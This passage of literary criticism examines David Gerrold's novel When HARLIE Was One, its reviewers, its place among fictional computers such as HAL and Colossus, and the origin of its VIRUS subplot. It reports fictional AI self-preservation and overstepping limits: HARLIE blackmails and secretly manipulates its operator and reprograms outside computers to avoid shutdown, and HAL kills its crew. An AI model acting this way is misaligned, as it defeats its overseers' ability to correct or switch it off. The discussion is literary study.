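One of Gauthier's objections is that HARLIE, which is supposed to have read nearly everything, can offer only a handful of definitions of love, most of which treat it as a feeling with a chemical cause. He expects the computer at least to know Thomas Aquinas's account, in which to love people is to will their good. He concludes that characters are only as smart as their authors. The criticism is fair, though any novelist who invents a mind better read than his own faces the same problem. HARLIE also spends much of the book managing Auberson and may have had reasons to tell him what he expected to hear, but nothing in Gauthier's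 account suggests that Gerrold intended this.

Gauthier is less convincing on the philosophy of mind. He accuses the book of substance dualism, Descartes's view that mind and body are two different kinds of thing, because the characters assume that a machine could have humanlike consciousness. He prefers Aristotle's view that a living being's form cannot be separated from its matter. But a person can believe that HARLIE is conscious without being a dualist. Functionalists, for example, think that a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. They can accept a mind made of circuits and still hold that it needs those circuits to exist. The plot requires HARLIE to depend on its circuits in this way, because it will die if the directors cut the power, while a soul of the kind Descartes described would survive. A functionalist reading would also explain why Gauthier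 finds the book both dualist and materialist, which he considers a paradox.

Gauthier's ethical objection is much stronger. Auberson tells the directors that the G.O.D. machine will solve the world's problems by calculating the greatest good for the greatest number. In principle it could work out what each person should have for breakfast. Nobody at the meeting asks who chose this standard, or what would be left for people to decide. HARLIE promises to serve humanity, but Gauthier argues that it really wants the power to choose which services people get. He has some sympathy for Elzer, who is right to be suspicious of HARLIE, though for the wrong reasons. He also thinks Gerrold made Elzer a feeble villain so that his suspicion would carry no weight.

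Gauthier believes the novel presents all this as a triumph. The ending makes that doubtful, because Auberson learns how thoroughly HARLIE has used him and is angry that HARLIE even resorted to blackmail. A reader can take the boardroom speech as the sales pitch of a man who has been fooled. The best evidence for Gauthier's reading is that Auberson more or less shrugs at the news, though the thought of HARLIE's death had left him deeply depressed a few pages earlier.

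He makes a weaker point by counting words. He reports that "know", "knowing" and "knowledge" occur about 637 times, but neither Auberson nor HARLIE asks what knowledge is, and the word "epistemology" never appears. But a novel can explore a question without using its technical name. Elzer asks whether HARLIE is sane, and the plot depends on how little Auberson can find out about a machine that rewrites its own instructions.

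Despite his criticisms, Gauthier highly recommends the book. He credits Gerrold with noticing, perhaps only half consciously, that a society devoted to satisfying individual wishes might end up handing itself over to a machine, and he ranks the novel with Clarke's *2001* and Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*. Eden, who also read the revised text, judged it "Great". He admired its scope and read HARLIE as a warning, calling a computer that can reason and blackmail "the stuff of nightmares". If Eden's reading is right, the book already contains much of what Gauthier thinks it lacks.

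Eden's own complaints are about the writing. He found a novel told almost entirely in dialogue a little tedious, and he wished that Annie Stimson, the only female character, would double-cross her lover or do anything except swoon over him. Gauthier calls her a "nerd fantasy". He noticed that she turns white during Auberson's speech to the board and expected her to take Auberson aside afterwards and raise some doubts, but she doesn't. Gerrold wanted to bring grown-up relationships into science fiction, and this part of his plan has aged worst. He could have let her speak up when he revised the novel, but he didn't.

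## HARLIE among the fictional computers of its time

Several thinking computers had already appeared in science fiction when HARLIE was introduced in December 1969, and most of them had killed people. The best known date from 1966 to 1968. Colossus is the title character of a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones that became a film in 1970. Mike runs the Moon colony in Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), and AM torments the last five human beings in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). HAL 9000 is the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Martin Caidin's novel *The God Machine* (1968) is about a military computer and a programmer who try to kill each other.

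| Computer | What it wants | Its power | How people try to stop it | How that ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Peace, under its own rule | American nuclear missiles, then Soviet ones too | Its designers secretly disarm the missiles | It catches them and stays in charge |
| Mike | Company and good jokes | Most of the machinery on the Moon | Hardly anyone knows it is awake, but Earth bombs the colony | The colony wins, and Mike falls silent |
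| AM | Revenge on humanity | Nearly everything left on Earth | Its prisoners kill one another to escape | It turns the last one into a creature with no mouth |
| HAL 9000 | To complete a secret mission | A spaceship and its crew's air | An astronaut disconnects its higher functions | HAL shuts down |
| Caidin's computer | Control over its controllers | The whole American war effort | A programmer fights it | A duel to the death |
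| HARLIE | To stay switched on | A keyboard and a telephone link | The directors threaten to cut its power | HARLIE gets its way |

### A computer without weapons

Three of these machines are products of the arms race. In Jones's novel, the Americans build Colossus to control their nuclear weapons, and it joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian. AM began as three computers, American, Russian and Chinese, which merged while waging a nuclear war, according to the literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000). Caidin's computer also runs a military system. In each case people hand over the weapons before they know what the machine is like, and by the time they find out, they can't simply switch it off.

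HARLIE has no missiles, and the company that owns it wants to recover its investment and can switch it off at any time. HARLIE therefore has to survive by persuading people and, when that looks too risky, by managing them without their knowledge.

SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* puts Colossus and Caidin's computer among huge machines with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up". It puts HARLIE and Mike in another group of self-aware machines that wonder about their own existence.

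Mike is the computer most like HARLIE. Its only friend at first is a repairman named Mannie, who explains which jokes are funny, much as Auberson explains people to HARLIE. Franklin calls Mike's role perhaps the most sympathetic given to a fictional computer in this period. Mike is also a skilled liar. It invents a revolutionary leader called Adam Selene, plays him over the telephone and on video, and fixes an election. HARLIE's manipulation of people was therefore not new in 1972. But Mannie knows about Mike's deceptions, while Auberson learns how thoroughly HARLIE has used him only after the board has voted.

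The G.O.D. machine has an older source. The novelist Michael Kurland begins *The computer in science fiction* with a joke about computer geniuses who feed all human knowledge into the most powerful machine ever built and ask it whether there is a god. "There is now," it replies. Fredric Brown told much the same story in "Answer" (1954), in which a man then lunges for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. HARLIE's design also promises a machine with access to all knowledge, but in Gerrold's novel somebody has to approve the budget, a problem Brown's scientists never face.

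Gerrold later made fun of people who build powerful computers in a list of memorable fictional computers for the software magazine SD Times. He complained that nobody in the *Terminator* films had learned anything from *Colossus*. Under another entry, he asked whether anyone ever stops to wonder if it is a good idea to give a machine so much power, a question the directors in his own novel don't consider for long enough.

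### What the magazines were offering

Lester del Rey reviewed Caidin's novel in the November 1969 issue of *If*, *Galaxy*'s sister magazine, a month before the first HARLIE story appeared. He thought it smoother than Caidin's earlier *Marooned* and worth reading, and he enjoyed the struggle between man and machine because Caidin "knows enough about both sides to make the fight a good one". But he thought the fight took over. Caidin needed a climax, and the hero's ingenious but rather contrived last battle weakened what the novel had to say about the growth of military power.

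*Kirkus Reviews* (1968) had been ruder about the hardcover. Its reviewer called the machine a "Frankenstein", found parts of the book leaden, and guessed that its audience lay somewhere between the readers of *Argosy*, a men's adventure magazine, and those of *Scientific American*.

Gerrold avoided Caidin's difficulty by making the climax a meeting. This required a lot of talk, which some of his reviewers disliked. He also used Caidin's title, "The God Machine", for his second HARLIE story in May 1970, when Caidin's paperback was still recent. That may be one reason the later titles spell "God" as an acronym, though the joke alone could explain it.

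Computers and robots in other magazine stories resembled HARLIE more closely than Caidin's did. *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* (1969) celebrated its twentieth anniversary in October with Isaac Asimov's "Feminine Intuition", the first story in twelve years about his robot psychologist, Susan Calvin. Her successor, Clinton Madarian, wants to build a robot whose thinking is less fixed than usual, so that it can guess. He hopes it will work out which of 300,000 nearby stars is most likely to have a habitable planet.

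This is the most expensive project in the company's history, and much of the story is about getting the directors to pay for it. The largest shareholder, Scott Robertson, worries that the public will hear the word "uncontrolled". Madarian suggests calling the robot "intuitive" instead. He asks a colleague not to use the word "genius" in front of the executives, in case it frightens them, and he counts on their habit of spending more money to try to recover what they have already lost.

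Like *When HARLIE Was One*, the story has a psychologist, an expensive thinking machine, a nervous board and a powerful shareholder. Gerrold may well have read it, but there is no evidence that he borrowed from it, and Asimov had been writing about the same robot company since the 1940s. The plots also differ. In Asimov's story, Madarian does the selling and the robot has no part in the office politics. In Gerrold's novel, Auberson believes he is doing the selling, but HARLIE has arranged much of it.

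The same issue had Philip K. Dick's "The Electric Ant", in which a businessman discovers that he is a robot. A punched tape in his chest supplies everything he perceives, and he tampers with it to see what happens. Two months later, *Galaxy* published a story in which HARLIE distorts its own senses. Dick's robot wants to find out what is real and HARLIE what people are like, but in 1969 both writers evidently thought that a machine might want to alter its own mind.

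*Galaxy* had printed Robert Silverberg's "Going Down Smooth" in August 1968. Its narrator is a computer that gives psychotherapy to humans and is going mad, which is nearly HARLIE's situation with the roles reversed.

Other fictional computers also recited or wrote poetry. In James Tiptree Jr.'s "Happiness Is a Warm Spaceship", the lead story in the November *If*, a young officer asks the ship's computer for its course and gets John Masefield's "Sea-Fever", because a crewmate who loves poems about water has set it up that way. HARLIE composes its own poems, as does the computer in Kurt Vonnegut's "EPICAC" (1950), whose operator passes off its love poems as his own to win a colleague. The computer falls in love with her too, and destroys itself when it learns that she can't marry a machine. HARLIE also takes an interest in its operator's love life, but has a more practical view of romance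 than EPICAC does.

### HARLIE and HAL

The unnamed reader who dismissed HARLIE as "redigested HAL 9000" had some reason to. *2001* came out the year before the first HARLIE story and was still being used to sell books in late 1969, when an advertisement in the November *If* recommended an anthology of 1968's best science fiction partly because it contained reviews "explaining THE SF picture of the year". HARLIE's name contains the letters H, A and L in that order. Both computers talk like people, deceive the people around them, and learn that those people may switch them off.

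After that they have little in common. HAL's makers order it to conceal the purpose of the voyage, and Franklin attributes its breakdown to the conflict between its logical nature and this lie. Network Computing's *12 Fictional Supercomputers I Hope Never Materialize* gives a simpler explanation, that HAL decides the mission is too important to share with a fallible crew. In both accounts, HAL follows its orders with disastrous results. Science Fiction Filmsite, a University of Michigan website, similarly describes a machine that keeps to its mission "a little bit too perfectly".

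HARLIE has no mission beyond Auberson's request for something profitable, and its best question is what anyone's purpose is. It chooses to behave oddly in the first story, and it lies without being ordered to. Unlike HAL, which murders astronauts when faced with disconnection, HARLIE submits a proposal and kills no one.

The two writers also treat the machine's upbringing differently. HAL mentions an instructor, Mr. Langley, who taught it a song, but only in its last minutes, as the astronaut David Bowman removes its memory. Gerrold made the relationship between a computer and its teacher the subject of his book. The blog review *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* reports the "redigested" charge but rejects it because HARLIE is "a completely different AI character", which seems right. Gerrold probably did borrow from HAL the situation of a talking computer that fights disconnection. Eden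 also placed the novel in the shadow of *2001*, though he found it more grounded in the present.

The publisher's 1972 blurb, with its references to chortling and "kooky verse", presented HARLIE as a lovable eccentric in danger from his employers rather than as another HAL. This was good marketing, since readers already had plenty of murderous computers, but it hid the more troubling half of the plot, in which HARLIE reprograms strangers' computers and resorts to blackmail.

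### HARLIE in the scholarship

Scholars have given HARLIE less attention than the killer computers. John B. Ower's *Manacle Forged Minds*, an essay on two images of the computer in science fiction, discusses AM and HAL. Ower wrote that the computer might have "the most awesome implications for man" of any modern technology. Franklin's survey, a few pages in an encyclopedia of computer science, runs from *Gulliver's Travels* to the 1990s and mentions Mike but not HARLIE.

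The most ambitious study from the period is Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction*, which the MIT Press published in 1980. Warrick examined more than 200 stories and novels from 1930 to 1977 and used ideas from the philosopher Ervin Laszlo to sort them into isolated, closed and open systems. The blogger behind *cybernetic science fiction*, who had a draft of the book, suspected that it celebrated "a grand epistemological fallacy". Her scheme still suggests a useful way to read Gerrold's plot. HARLIE has already opened the system by telephone when the directors debate whether to switch it off, though they think they own an isolated machine.

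Constance M. Mellott devoted half of a 1984 essay to the novel. Author Wars' *Two Views of the Sentient Computer* records that she paired it with Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), about a program that becomes self-aware while spreading from computer to computer. P-1 is a better match for HARLIE than HAL is, because it also gets its power from other people's machines.

### The program called VIRUS

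The novel also has a small place in the history of computing, connected with HARLIE's use of outside computers. In a passage that appears in Bellovin's 1992 post, one character asks another whether he remembers the VIRUS program. Once loaded into a computer with an automatic telephone dialler, the program calls numbers at random until another computer answers, then copies itself across and erases itself from the first machine. Its author also wrote a cure, VACCINE, and charged for it.

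Then a bad telephone connection garbles a copy, which loses the instruction to erase itself. Each computer it infects stays infected and calls others, until every computer with a telephone link might have the program. The speaker explains that a person could use VIRUS to take information from any computer without detection, or to falsify it. That would be a serious temptation for a computer in HARLIE's position.

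The computer scientist Eugene Spafford wrote that, to his knowledge, Gerrold was the first to use "virus" in print for something that infects a computer. He made the claim in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), his report on a program that spread to thousands of machines in November 1988. He attributes VIRUS to an unethical scientist who planned to sell VACCINE, and he says that the mutation stopped the cure from working. Bellovin's extracts don't mention that the cure failed, but he left gaps in them, so both accounts can be right.

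By Spafford's own definitions, Gerrold's VIRUS is closer to a worm, which runs by itself and sends complete working copies to other machines. A virus, in his sense, attaches itself to another program and can't run until that program does. Bellovin saw no essential difference between the two.

Gregory Benford described a computer virus in fiction before Gerrold did, in his story "The Scarred Man", which appeared in the magazine *Venture Science Fiction* in May 1970. In it, a program called VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random and reprograms the computers that answer, and a second program called VACCINE removes it. The names and method match Gerrold's so closely that he must have known the story or heard about it. He more or less admits this when his character says that a science fiction writer "wrote a story about it".

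Spafford wrote that the word first appeared in Gerrold's short stories about the G.O.D. machine, but he named none of them and cited only the novel. Bellovin did not know whether the passage had been in the magazine, and this is still unknown. Even if it had been, Gerrold would not have priority, because the passage mentions an earlier story about VIRUS and so can hardly be the first. Of the three HARLIE stories with "God" or "G.O.D." in the title, only "The God Machine" came out early enough to compete with Benford's story, and it appeared in the same month.

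Benford's story was already in print in 1970, so Gerrold didn't need John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* to prompt the line about a science fiction writer. May thought the line might be a later addition inspired by Brunner's book.

May could still be right that Gerrold described deleting the section, but wrong about the edition. May said he had read the interviews around the time of the 1988 worm. Release 2.0 had come out that July, and Spafford notes that the new edition "has been 'updated' to omit this subplot about VIRUS". Gerrold was probably explaining this recent cut, which May later attributed to the 1972 edition.

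Only an early copy can prove that the passage was in the first printing, and the copyright date doesn't reliably identify the printing. The Computer History Museum dates its Ballantine copy to 1972, but that copy is probably from the second printing, in March 1975. Its identifying number ends in 150, which is probably the price in cents, and Ballantine charged $1.50 only for that printing. Bellovin's "copyright 1972" could describe either printing. Bellovin (2003) was still defending Gerrold's claim against Brunner's eleven years later, on a mailing list for network operators, using publication dates from the Library of Congress catalogue.

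Scientific American credits Fred Cohen, not Benford or Gerrold, with coining the term "virus" and says he defined it mathematically in his 1986 doctoral thesis. Spafford agrees that Cohen was the first to use the term formally, for a program that infects others by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. But he adds that Cohen credited the terminology to his adviser, Leonard Adleman, in the thesis. It is unknown whether Adleman had read Benford or Gerrold, and he could easily have thought of the comparison to a biological virus himself.

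Gerrold's reason for dropping the subplot is also unknown. Real viruses were spreading on floppy disks by 1988, and a program that dialled random telephone numbers may have looked dated. The timing was unlucky, because the Internet worm put self-copying programs in the newspapers less than four months later. Dropping the subplot also makes Eden's praise of the novel for anticipating computer viruses a little odd, since he read the revised text. Either some mention of viruses survived the revision, or he was praising a passage his copy no longer contained.
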